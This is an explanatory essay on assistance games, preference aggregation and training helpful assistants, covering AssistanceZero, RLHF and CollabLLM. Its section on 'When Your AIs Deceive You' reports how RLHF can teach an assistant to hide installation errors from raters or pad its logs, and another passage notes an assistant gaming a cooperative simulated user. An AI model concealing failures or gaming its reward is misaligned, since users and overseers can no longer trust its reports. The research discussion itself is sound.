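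Gibbard's theorem has exceptions. If each person has one ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it, a robot serving three people can use the middle request, and nobody gains by exaggerating. Payments between people can also make honesty worthwhile. Fickinger and colleagues rule out both remedies for their setting, because rewards in real tasks often have several peaks and they don't want users to pay the robot or one another.

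### Making lies expensive

They rely instead on the fact that demonstrations often have real consequences for the people giving them. In their bandit game, each person already knows what every arm is worth to them. The robot lets people pull arms for a while, sees which arms they choose but not what they earn, and then chooses for the group. If the arms were restaurants, Anna would have to eat at whichever one she chose to show the robot.

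Even honest people are hard to serve in this game. If Anna always picks her favourite, fish, and Ben always picks his, curry, the robot never finds out that both quite like pizza. Copying the favourite would work perfectly for one person, but when the robot chooses for several people, it can miss a better compromise on every later evening.

But lying now has a price. Suppose the robot treats each person's most frequent choice as a vote. To vote for pizza, Anna has to give up fish on at least half of her T evenings, at a loss of 0.2 each time, or at least 0.1 × T in all. The robot's final choice can gain her at most 0.6, so if T is more than 6, no lie is worth it. Fickinger and colleagues prove the general condition

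T > 2 × (value of the best option) / (gap between the best and second best).

Someone who valued the top two options at 0.5 and 0.48 would need more than 50 evenings.

This arithmetic covers a single decision by the robot. If the robot chose dinner every night for a year, a successful lie could gain Anna up to 365 times as much, and she would need more than 2,190 evenings of her own first. The December paper has a similar condition. If rewards are whole numbers up to M, honesty is always best once people care more than M times as much about the direct results of their demonstrations as about what the robot does afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements *collegial*, because people do a large share of the work themselves. Such an arrangement suits a robot that helps a team occasionally, but not one that takes over most of the work.

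Smaller stakes still discourage lying. Suppose three flatmates vote on a restaurant, with ties broken at random, and fish, pizza and curry are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Anna. The others vote for pizza and curry. If she votes for fish, the three-way tie is worth a third to her on average, so she gains about 0.07 by voting for pizza instead. If each person first had to eat at the restaurant they voted for, voting for pizza would also lose her 0.1 on that meal, so she would vote honestly. The share of all possible utilities that give someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth when the demonstration counts as much as the robot's choice.

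Fickinger and colleagues use the idea to explain the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks, at almost no risk to themselves. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, which is plausible, though nobody tested it.

Their last mechanism is designed to find compromises like the pizzeria. The robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so people work down their lists from the top. An option earns 1 point for each first choice, half a point for each second choice, a third of a point for each third choice, and so on. About half the time, the robot stops early and picks an option completely at random. Otherwise, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points. They prove that with M options,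 the best possible total is at most about √(M log M) times the mechanism's average total, up to a constant factor. For 100 options, √(M log M) is about 21. In the restaurant example, the robot would choose the pizzeria only about 30 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it always chose at random.

People would still disagree if each had their own robot. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) studies several people, or *principals*, who each set rules for agents with private information. Whether one principal's agents will report honestly can depend on another principal's rules, so when one principal changes their rules, the other may have to do the same. Such a game may have no stable set of rules, and a 1982 theorem by the economist Roger Myerson guarantees only a weaker solution. Machines without interests of their own should at least report honestly to their owners.

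### Comparing one person with another

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but not what they should be. Anna's utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as giving her ten times the weight. Fickinger and colleagues fix the unit by assuming that each person's rewards add up to 1. This favours picky people, even though it looks neutral. If Anna likes only one film out of ten, she gives it 1 point, while Ben, who enjoys five of them equally, gives each 0.2.

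Some difficulties would remain even with an honest common scale. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, who enjoys everything so much more than other people do that maximising the sum of utilities means giving it whatever it wants. Russell lists this among the open problems of one robot serving many humans, along with what he calls the Somalia problem. A robot that cared equally about everyone would leave Anna's kitchen to help people in greater need abroad, and few people would buy one. Yet Russell also rejects robots that care only about their owners, and the economist Robin Hanson criticises him for this in a review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Lawyers and employees already serve one side within the limits of the law, which suggests a middle course, though somebody still has to set the limits.

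### Sadism, envy and favourites

Ben may also care about how Anna's life goes. Suppose his utility is

his own well-being + c × Anna's well-being,

where c is positive if he is fond of her and negative if he resents her. If Anna cares only about herself, the sum of their utilities counts her well-being 1 + c times. With c at −0.5, the robot gives her half the weight it gives Ben, just because he dislikes her. Three people like Ben would bring her weight down to −0.5, and the robot would then have a reason to hurt her.

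The hatred needn't be strong if enough people share it. With c at −0.01, 101 people are enough. The philosopher R. M. Hare responded to such cases by arguing that no real Nazis hated anyone intensely enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that one can increase the number of Nazis. Chang also cites Harsanyi, who accepted in 1988 that a large enough majority would make the sum favour murder.

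Harsanyi had already proposed in 1977 to leave sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum. Russell's slides contain the same remedy, which is to "zero out" negative altruism, including pride and envy. In the formula, this means replacing every negative c with 0. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and excluded all preferences about what other people get, even kind ones, because counting them gives some people's well-being more weight than others'. Russell's rule also has this problem. If Anna has ten friends who each have a c of 0.1, her well-being counts twice as much as that of a neighbour with no friends.

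Envy is harder to judge than sadism. Ben's resentment of Anna's larger room may be spite, or it may be a complaint that the rooms are unfair, and a rule that discards the resentment would ignore that complaint too. Motives are also hard to infer from behaviour. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant who favours a segregated law school may feel contempt for Black people or may want less competition. If a robot discounts preferences based on contempt, he has an incentive to say he only wants less competition.

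An AI system could also become malicious through training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that might teach a system to be spiteful, but notes that less spiteful systems might be easier to exploit.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi also argues that ethics should use the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. A patient with pneumonia who asks for a useless drug really wants the one that works. Harsanyi disregards compulsions too, such as washing one's hands dozens of times a day. This makes sense for the patient, but nobody can observe informed preferences directly, so a robot that relies on them has more room to overrule what people ask for.

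Russell objected to installing values in machines, but somebody still has to choose the weights, the common scale and the list of preferences that don't count, which seems to bring back what he wanted to avoid. Dworkin replies that the exclusions follow from the reason for adding up utilities, which is that everyone matters equally. A preference that some people should count for less contradicts that. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that ignoring part of what people want also treats them unequally. Chang agrees with Dworkin's conclusion but thinks he overstates the argument. In Chang's view, one can count the Nazi's preference without contradiction, but any sufficiently popular prejudice could then determine the policy.

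Dworkin's reply works well for sadism but badly for envy. The designer could better answer that counting every preference is no more neutral than excluding some, since it lets Anna's treatment depend on how many people dislike her. But the designer then concedes that a robot serving several people doesn't learn part of its objective from them, and errors in that part are as hard to correct as errors in any fixed objective.

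Exclusion can also conflict with the Pareto condition. If Anna and Ben each minded the other's gains twice as much as they enjoyed their own, both would rather have 5 units of well-being each than 6. A robot that ignored their envy would give them 6 each and leave both less satisfied by their own standards. Chang would let unanimous preferences override the exclusions, so his robot would give Anna and Ben 5 each.

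## Solving large assistance games by computer

An assistance game is hard to solve even when the robot serves only one person. The imaginary coordinator turns the game into a POMDP, but the robot then has to plan for the beliefs it might hold later. Before it slices bread for Anna, it should consider what she might do next, what it would infer from that, and how it would respond. If the robot and Anna each have ten possible actions per round, the next five rounds could go ten billion ways, and each may leave the robot with a different belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that even Malik and colleagues' faster method is too slow to use while a robot is working.

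The robot also needs a model of human behaviour to practise with, because training takes far more hours than real people could give. If that model is wrong, the robot learns to help people as the model describes them, not as they are.

Early researchers avoided both problems by keeping the games tiny. Most games had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting particular gemstones in a small grid. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, tackled a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

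### A house that only one player can see

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. Its world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. A player can move a step, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are available at any moment. The goal is to build one of a collection of houses that volunteers designed for an earlier project. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does, and the two can't talk.

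Every correct placement or removal earns 1 point and every wrong one loses 1, whether the person or the assistant makes it. If the assistant is 80 per cent sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If it is less than 50 per cent sure, it does better to wait. Some jobs need little information. The assistant can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but adding decorations requires a much better idea of the house the person wants.

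### Why trial and error fails

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. They trained the assistant with a simulated person and tested it on houses it had never seen.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's block actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
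| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

An untrained assistant places blocks more or less at random, and nearly all of them are wrong. Early on, it mostly learns that building loses points, so it stops building and never discovers that well-informed building gains points. The reward is also very noisy, because it includes points from the person's blocks, which the assistant hardly affects, and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

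The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and gave it extra training in choosing the right block type. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. The assistant still barely helped, even though this version no longer solves the assistance game.

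### Looking ahead without knowing the goal

AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by simulating possible moves. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules. In an assistance game, what happens next depends on the person, and the reward depends on a goal that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero fills both gaps with a neural network that reads everything that has happened so far and has four outputs:

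- *policy*: how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- *value*: how much reward to expect from now on
- *goal*: the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- *next human action*: the probability of each thing the person might do

A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead.

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions with a high estimated value and actions that the policy output recommends but the search has rarely tried.
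2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out where the blocks would then be, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a sequence of events it hasn't examined before, which the network then evaluates.
5. It uses the result to update its estimates for all the actions that led there.

The search does this 100 times for each decision in training, and the assistant tends to take the action the search tried most. The network also receives the simulated human actions as input, so its estimate of the goal changes as the search goes deeper. The search can therefore account for what the assistant would learn by waiting, which approximates planning over future beliefs.

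The goal output consists of only 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of the 1,100 positions, although there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of a block because each block earns its point separately. But they don't show which blocks go together, so they would be insufficient if the value of a red door depended on the colour of the walls, and many human preferences depend on such combinations.

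Training alternates between playing games and adjusting the network to reduce a *loss*, a measure of error with five parts. The policy output should match the choices of the search, and the value output should match the reward that followed. The goal output should give a high probability to the real house, which the simulator can reveal afterwards, and the fourth output should give a high probability to the person's actual actions. The last part of the loss keeps the goal output close to the guesses it made during the game, to stop the network fitting too closely to the latest houses. Without this part, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25 to 18 per cent in a smaller test, though the margins of error overlap. Without a memory of earlier events, the share fell to about zero.

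Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time, from a noisy reward. When they also trained the PPO network to predict the house, the assistant did not improve, which suggests that prediction alone is not enough. AssistanceZero did not need its search after training, since its policy output alone built 27.3 per cent of the house. The search seems to matter because, during training, it turns predictions about the goal into good examples of what to do.

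### Choosing a person to practise with

To find a realistic human model, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then compared eight models of three kinds. Two learned to maximize reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate people from recordings of them building alone, building with help, or both. The last three each combined one of these imitators with a search for actions that earn more reward, a method called piKL. For the imitation and piKL models, the table shows the versions that used all the recordings.

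| Human model | Error in predicting real people (lower is better) | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.2 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 2.0 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The models that only pursued reward built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The imitators predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because their small mistakes added up. Adding planning to the imitators made their predictions slightly worse but brought their speed close to that of real people. This was partly because the researchers tuned piKL to match human speed, using a setting that controls how far it may depart from the imitator's behavior.

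They also trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-only models did worst. One of those two, the PPO model, roughly corresponds to the noisily rational person assumed in most preference inference, so this is evidence against using that assumption for long tasks. It is less clear what the result implies for a single choice, such as between coffee and tea.

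The chosen human model also has a weakness, which is that it plans as if the assistant will do nothing. It therefore never plans to teach, and can only copy the teaching in the recordings. As a result, AssistanceZero optimizes the robot's policy for one fixed kind of person instead of searching for the best pair of human and robot policies. Language assistants have a similar problem. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a language model playing the user may fail with real people.

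### Sixteen builders and four kinds of help

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their AssistanceZero assistant with one trained by imitation, which first learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the goal, as autocomplete does, and then to copy the expert helper in the recordings. When working with the piKL person, the imitation-trained assistant built about 3 per cent of the house and reduced the person's block actions from 245 to 241. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent and reduced them to 179.

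Sixteen people then built a house with each assistant, with a human expert, and alone. After a practice round, each person built the same house in every condition, and the order of the conditions varied. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Helper | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer block actions when they built with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

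The comparison put imitation at a disadvantage, because the recordings contained only nine sessions with the expert helper, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million simulated steps. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the imitator, but tuning can't replace missing examples. The result shows that an assistance game can produce a useful helper from very little human data, but not how well an imitator would have done with many more recordings.

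The researchers also didn't test against full RLHF. They explain that RLHF usually compares single responses, and that more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, so a rater would have to judge whether a step left was better than a step up. This is a fair reason, but without that comparison the study can't settle whether assistance games work better than RLHF. The study also covers only one kind of task, in which each person had an exact blueprint and so had no gaps or conflicts in what they wanted. Nobody tried to switch the assistant off, so the study provides no evidence on the safety argument that first made assistance games attractive.

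### What a learning pair can guarantee

AssistanceZero works in practice, but its policy isn't guaranteed to be close to the best. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, Anna has a wish that only she knows. She takes an action, the robot responds, and both receive a reward. Unlike in the original game, the robot sees the reward, but Anna's wish may change from round to round.

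Suppose Anna has two buttons and six possible cravings, all equally likely. The robot can cook a pie that satisfies cravings 1 to 3, a stew that satisfies 4 to 6, or a curry that satisfies 2 to 5. Anna and the robot need a code that assigns a dish to each button. Pie and stew together cover all six cravings, while curry with either of the others covers only five.

The number of codes grows rapidly with the number of options. If there are ten wishes, five signals and ten responses, there are 5¹⁰ ways for Anna to signal and 10⁵ ways for the robot to respond, or about a trillion pairs of policies. The proof reduces this number in two steps. First, as in Malik and colleagues' method, Anna's best signals follow from the robot's responses, so only the responses need choosing. Second, extra responses have diminishing returns. Curry alone covers four cravings, but if pie is already on one button,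 adding curry covers only two more. Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*, and efficient methods can find good, though not always perfect, solutions to problems that have it.

Those methods guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore measure *approximate regret*, which is how far the pair's total reward falls below 63 per cent of what the best fixed code would have earned. They prove that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve a large class of problems that seem intractable. "Optimal" in the title therefore means the best reward that an efficient algorithm can guarantee, which may be well below what the best code would earn.

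Anna has to learn by a set procedure too. Her algorithm simulates a coordinator that keeps improving a plan for both players, and she follows her half. The robot doesn't see the plan, so it learns by trial and error how to respond to each of her signals. The method works because the coordinator seldom changes the plan and the robot adapts quickly to each change. The average shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code for spelling out Anna's new instructions to the robot, halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many.

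These guarantees are far from covering a household robot. With five signals and ten responses, the bound for the version without an agreed code is uninformative until after about 20 million rounds, even if one ignores its logarithmic factor and sets its unstated constant to 1. A pair might learn much faster than this worst case, but only if Anna follows the algorithm, and no real person would. The theorem also requires that her wishes don't depend on earlier rounds. If an adversary can choose each wish after watching the pair learn, it can hold them to an average of 0.5 per round in a game with five wishes and four signals. Some fixed code would have earned at least 0.8, so the pair gets at most 62.5 per cent of what was possible with a fixed code, just under the 63 per cent standard. The guarantee also doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want, although such an assistant is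 not an adversary of this kind.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long task with one fixed goal, which is the case AssistanceZero handles.

### Goals that nobody listed

Both approaches start with a fixed set of possible goals, but Anna's real requests seldom fit one. She might ask for cake ingredients, decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, then remember that one guest can't eat dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game in which the person's goals are a changing set of sentences. Exact inference is impossible in such a game, so a language model proposes sets of goals and compares them two at a time, judging which fits the conversation better. A set that collects 8 points for wins and 2 for losses scores 0.8. The assistant acts on sets with high and stable scores.

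In shopping, household-robot and coding tasks with simulated users, this assistant matched users' wishes better than assistants that didn't track goals. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal. It gives up the guarantees so that it can consider goals that no designer thought of.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick, an arrangement engineers call *shared autonomy*. A language model suggests goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the table until about 95 per cent of new suggestions would repeat earlier ones. The robot then raises the probability of the goals that fit the person's joystick movements. When one goal passes 80 per cent, the robot begins to help, but its movements count for only a tenth of the result, so the person can always overrule it. If the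 person's movements point away from every suggested goal, the robot stops helping and the language model suggests new ones.

The robot treats unexpected movements as a sign that its list of goals is incomplete, not as mistakes. However, it defers because of a limit the designers set, not because it is uncertain. In a study with 12 people, tasks took about as long as with the joystick alone, but people spent less of that time steering. Eleven of the 12 preferred this system to the joystick alone and to two other assistants.

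Other work on shared autonomy studies how much a robot should help and how a person can tell what it is trying to do. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains goal inference and the level of help together, and its analysis shows that a robot should help less when its estimate of the goal is less certain. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot's movements show which goal it has inferred, so the user can correct a wrong guess early. For example, if a tissue and a cup lie in roughly the same direction, the most efficient path to the tissue could also lead to the cup, so the arm moves in a way that clearly points to the tissue.

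Helping with a task can also hinder a person who wants to learn it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for drone racing that sometimes lets learners fail. They argue that coaching isn't an assistance game, because the learner wants to fly well now while the coach is rewarded for how well the learner would fly alone. One could include future skill in what the learner wants, but then her behaviour during a lap would be poor evidence of that preference.

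Wang and colleagues successfully trained their coach with PPO, the method that failed in Minecraft. Their problem was much easier for PPO because the coach only had to decide how much to help on two controls, and its training data included the simulated learner's skill level. It had to estimate skill only when working with real people. In a study with 33 people, average lap times fell by 27.9 per cent after about 40 minutes with this coach, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 per cent with two others. With 11 people in each group, the differences between the coaches were not statistically significant.

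## Assistance games and today's language-model assistants

Companies don't train chatbots and coding agents by solving assistance games. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which also starts from the problem that nobody can write down what people want. RLHF learns a reward from people's judgements, but then uses it much as the standard model uses a fixed objective.

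### How RLHF works

1. Developers train a neural network to predict text, then train it further to imitate good answers that people have written.
2. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this for many requests.
3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that would explain the raters' choices. It usually treats raters as noisily rational, as the robot treated Anna when she walked for coffee.
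4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant until its answers get high scores.

In an assistance game, the machine acts alongside the person whose reward it is trying to maximize and keeps learning about her preferences. In RLHF, the raters finish their work before the user starts a conversation, and the reward model doesn't change during it. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which averages over any uncertainty about what this particular user wants.

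Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rewarding single answers also discourages questions. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot for a recipe and is 70 per cent likely to want a quick one. The right kind of recipe scores 10 and the wrong kind 0, so guessing that she wants a quick one scores 7 on average. A question contains no recipe, so raters who see only that message might score it 5, which would teach the model to guess. If the reward covered the whole conversation and deducted one point for the extra message, asking first and then giving the right recipe would score 9.

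RLHF doesn't require raters to judge single answers, though, and they could give good questions high marks. The assistant also reads Anna's earlier messages, so it can adapt to her even though the reward model doesn't change.

Lawrence Chan, who led the research on robots that help people choose among slot machines, looked back on that work in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026). He writes that by 2022 training against a reward model had become the default, though in a much cruder form than researchers on assistance games had proposed. He thinks assistance games never caught on because they were too hard to apply to large models and because the theory wasn't very fruitful.

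### Learning and acting in one policy

In a 2020 paper, Rohin Shah and colleagues compared two ways for a machine to help somebody whose wishes it doesn't know, which Shah described in an interview with the podcast TalkRL. In one design, a learning module estimates what the person wants and passes its estimate to an acting module. The estimate can be a full probability distribution, so this machine may be just as uncertain as one in an assistance game. But the acting module maximises the average reward on the assumption that no more evidence will arrive, as the robot does when it cooks while Anna is out. In the other design, a single policy both learns and acts.

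In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so a single policy can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. The robot with two modules can't form this plan, because its acting module has no way to ask a question. It must either guess the filling or leave all the baking until she gets home.

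A robot with a single policy also asks more sensible questions. A robot built only to learn Alice's reward function might ask when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens landed from Mars, because each answer would reveal something about her preferences. A robot that considers what it is likely to do with the answers can postpone the last question until the answer is likely to affect its actions.

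It can also learn from Alice's actions in the middle of a job. While loading the dishwasher, it may notice her collecting ingredients and fetch a mixing bowl. The robot with two modules would have to watch her bake one cake before it could help with the next. According to Shah, switching between the modules every ten steps wouldn't solve the problem, because neither module would take the other into account.

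These advantages disappear if Alice can communicate only before the robot starts work. Shah says the two designs are equivalent in that case. The paper also describes ideal policies without settling how to find them. Shah distinguishes between how people train a system and how it behaves afterwards, and he thinks human feedback could train a system to behave like the single policy. His argument is therefore not an objection to RLHF itself, but to get this behavior, developers would have to reward the assistant for making the crust and then asking.

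### Raters who see only part of the situation

Ratings can also mislead when raters don't see everything the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with an example in which an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can install a package normally, which shows an error if the installation fails, or it can add a command that hides errors. If the log doesn't mention the package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

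Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no message thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure. Not trying is worth 0. The other numbers, which are made up, are as follows.

| | Real value | Value according to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installation works | 10 | 10 |
| It fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the assistant hides the error | −6 | −1.2 |
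| Average if the assistant shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Average if the assistant hides errors | 2 | 4.4 |

RLHF would teach this assistant to hide errors unless raters believed that more than two thirds of empty logs meant a hidden failure.

An assistant can get better ratings by making people overestimate its work, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. They also describe *overjustification*, in which an assistant does worse work to stop people underestimating it. For instance, if a package installs silently, a suspicious rater might assume that the assistant skipped the installation, so the assistant learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that she worked last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

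They prove that at least one of these two faults must appear whenever RLHF goes wrong for this reason. An assistant that gets the best possible ratings without doing the best possible work must inflate, overjustify, or do both, compared with one that does the best work but doesn't get the best ratings. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also covers methods that train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

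The training system could account for what raters can see and what they believe about the rest. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, a version that did this found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors. No number of comparisons can show what the rater thinks of that difference. The method also requires knowing what each rater believes, although small mistakes about those beliefs do little harm when the ratings contain enough information.

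### A conversation as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper on the Minecraft assistant by proposing to replace RLHF in language models with an assistance game. The game would have these parts:

| Part of the game | In a conversation |
|---|---|
| State | All the messages so far |
| Actions | The next message from the person or the assistant |
| Reward parameters θ | A written description of a task, which the assistant never sees |
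| Human model | A language model playing someone who wants that task done |
| Reward | Another language model's judgement, at the end, of whether the assistant completed the task |

Developers would collect a large set of task descriptions and could use real chat records to improve the simulated person. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, at least when a task is too complicated to describe in a message or two.

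The researchers say in their introduction that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the reward depends on what the person wants, not on her feedback. But when they describe the plan, they claim only that it would reduce those incentives. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from a judge that knew the task.

The weaker claim is right about one kind of deception. If the user asked for a cheap hotel and the assistant talked her into an expensive one, she might go away happy, but the judge would detect that the booking didn't match the description. In the installation example, however, the judge has the information that the user wants the package, but if it reads only the conversation and the log, it has no more evidence than the rater had about whether the assistant hid a failure. This plan bases the reward on a judge's opinion of the state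 of the world, rather than on the actual state as in an assistance game.

Hidden tests are better in this respect because they check the program itself. An assistant would have a reason to fix a bug the user hadn't noticed, as long as a test detected it. But Emmons and colleagues' theorem implies that even a perfect reward wouldn't guarantee that an assistant lets a person see everything.

Researchers have since trained assistants in much this way. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, a language model extracts users' aims from real conversations. Judges who know the aim score each new conversation, but the assistant never sees the aim. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares outside judges with rewards that come directly from the simulated user. Assistants trained on the simulated user's rewards did better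 and needed much less computing. However, the results include a measure of satisfaction, and a deceived user may also be satisfied. Dropping the outside judge would remove the part of the plan that was supposed to discourage deception.

### Training models to ask questions

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to consider where a conversation was going. Another language model played a user with a hidden goal. To score a possible reply, the researchers simulated several ways the conversation might continue for the next few turns, then averaged

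task success + engagement − a penalty for length.

Task success measured how close the result came to the hidden goal, and a language model judged engagement. In one test, the user wanted a program to split a text file into words. The original model guessed the details, and its program removed common words the user wanted to keep. The trained model asked a question first and then produced a correct program. A judge that scored only the immediate reply for helpfulness gave a higher score to the wrong guess, but looking two or three turns ahead gave the question a much higher score.

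The researchers also tried simply instructing the original model to ask questions. The table compares it with one of the four trained versions.

| | Similarity to a target document | Programs that passed their tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Instructed to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on simulated conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

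Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5 per cent over the instructed model, with absolute gains of between 1.8 and 4 points. Unlike the reward in an assistance game, theirs includes an engagement score that can reward a question even if the answer is useless. Still, looking ahead seems to matter in itself, because training on the same mixture of scores without it worked less well on the document task.

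The researchers then tested the model on a set of ambiguous and clear questions that it hadn't trained on.

| | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| Original Llama model | 16% | 90% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 72% |

The trained model asked for clarification more often than GPT-4o, both when questions were ambiguous and when they were clear. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when needed, the trained model does better than GPT-4o only when more than about 38 per cent of questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table doesn't show how often current models ask.

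In a study, 201 people each wrote a document with CollabLLM, the original model or the instructed model. CollabLLM users were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than users of the original model and spent 10.4 per cent less time on the task. They spent 15.6 per cent less time than users of the instructed model, which often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

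*SpeakRL* (2025) teaches a model to recognise when a request lacks some detail and to ask for it. The model is trained on 25,000 artificial conversations that include ambiguous requests. After training, its success rate was 80 per cent higher than before and about 5 per cent higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

An assistant can also learn bad habits from training with a simulated user that is a poor model of a human. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the assistant earned reward for getting information about a hidden goal. It learned to ask whether the user had anything to add, because the overly cooperative simulated user would answer by revealing the next part of the goal. This earned high rewards in training but didn't work on harder tasks that called for precise questions, so the researchers switched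 to a stricter simulated user for training.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers avoid inferring goals altogether. They train an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions can affect what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the assistant

its usual reward + c × the person's empowerment,

where c sets how much empowerment counts and the usual reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions.

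On the project's website, Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person facing four closed doors. A robot that tries to infer her goal might wrongly decide that she wants door B and open only B. A robot that increases her empowerment opens B and C, which helps her even though the robot doesn't know her goal. Door A is too small for her, and D leads to the same place as C, so opening either would give her nowhere new to go.

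In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier empowerment methods looked only one step ahead, while theirs estimates a person's influence over many steps. They prefer empowerment to inferring rewards partly because a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do serious harm.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues apply the idea to an assistant that suggests code. The assistant writes the parts that are easy to predict and stops where the programmer has a real choice. It learns this from existing text, without ratings. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time.

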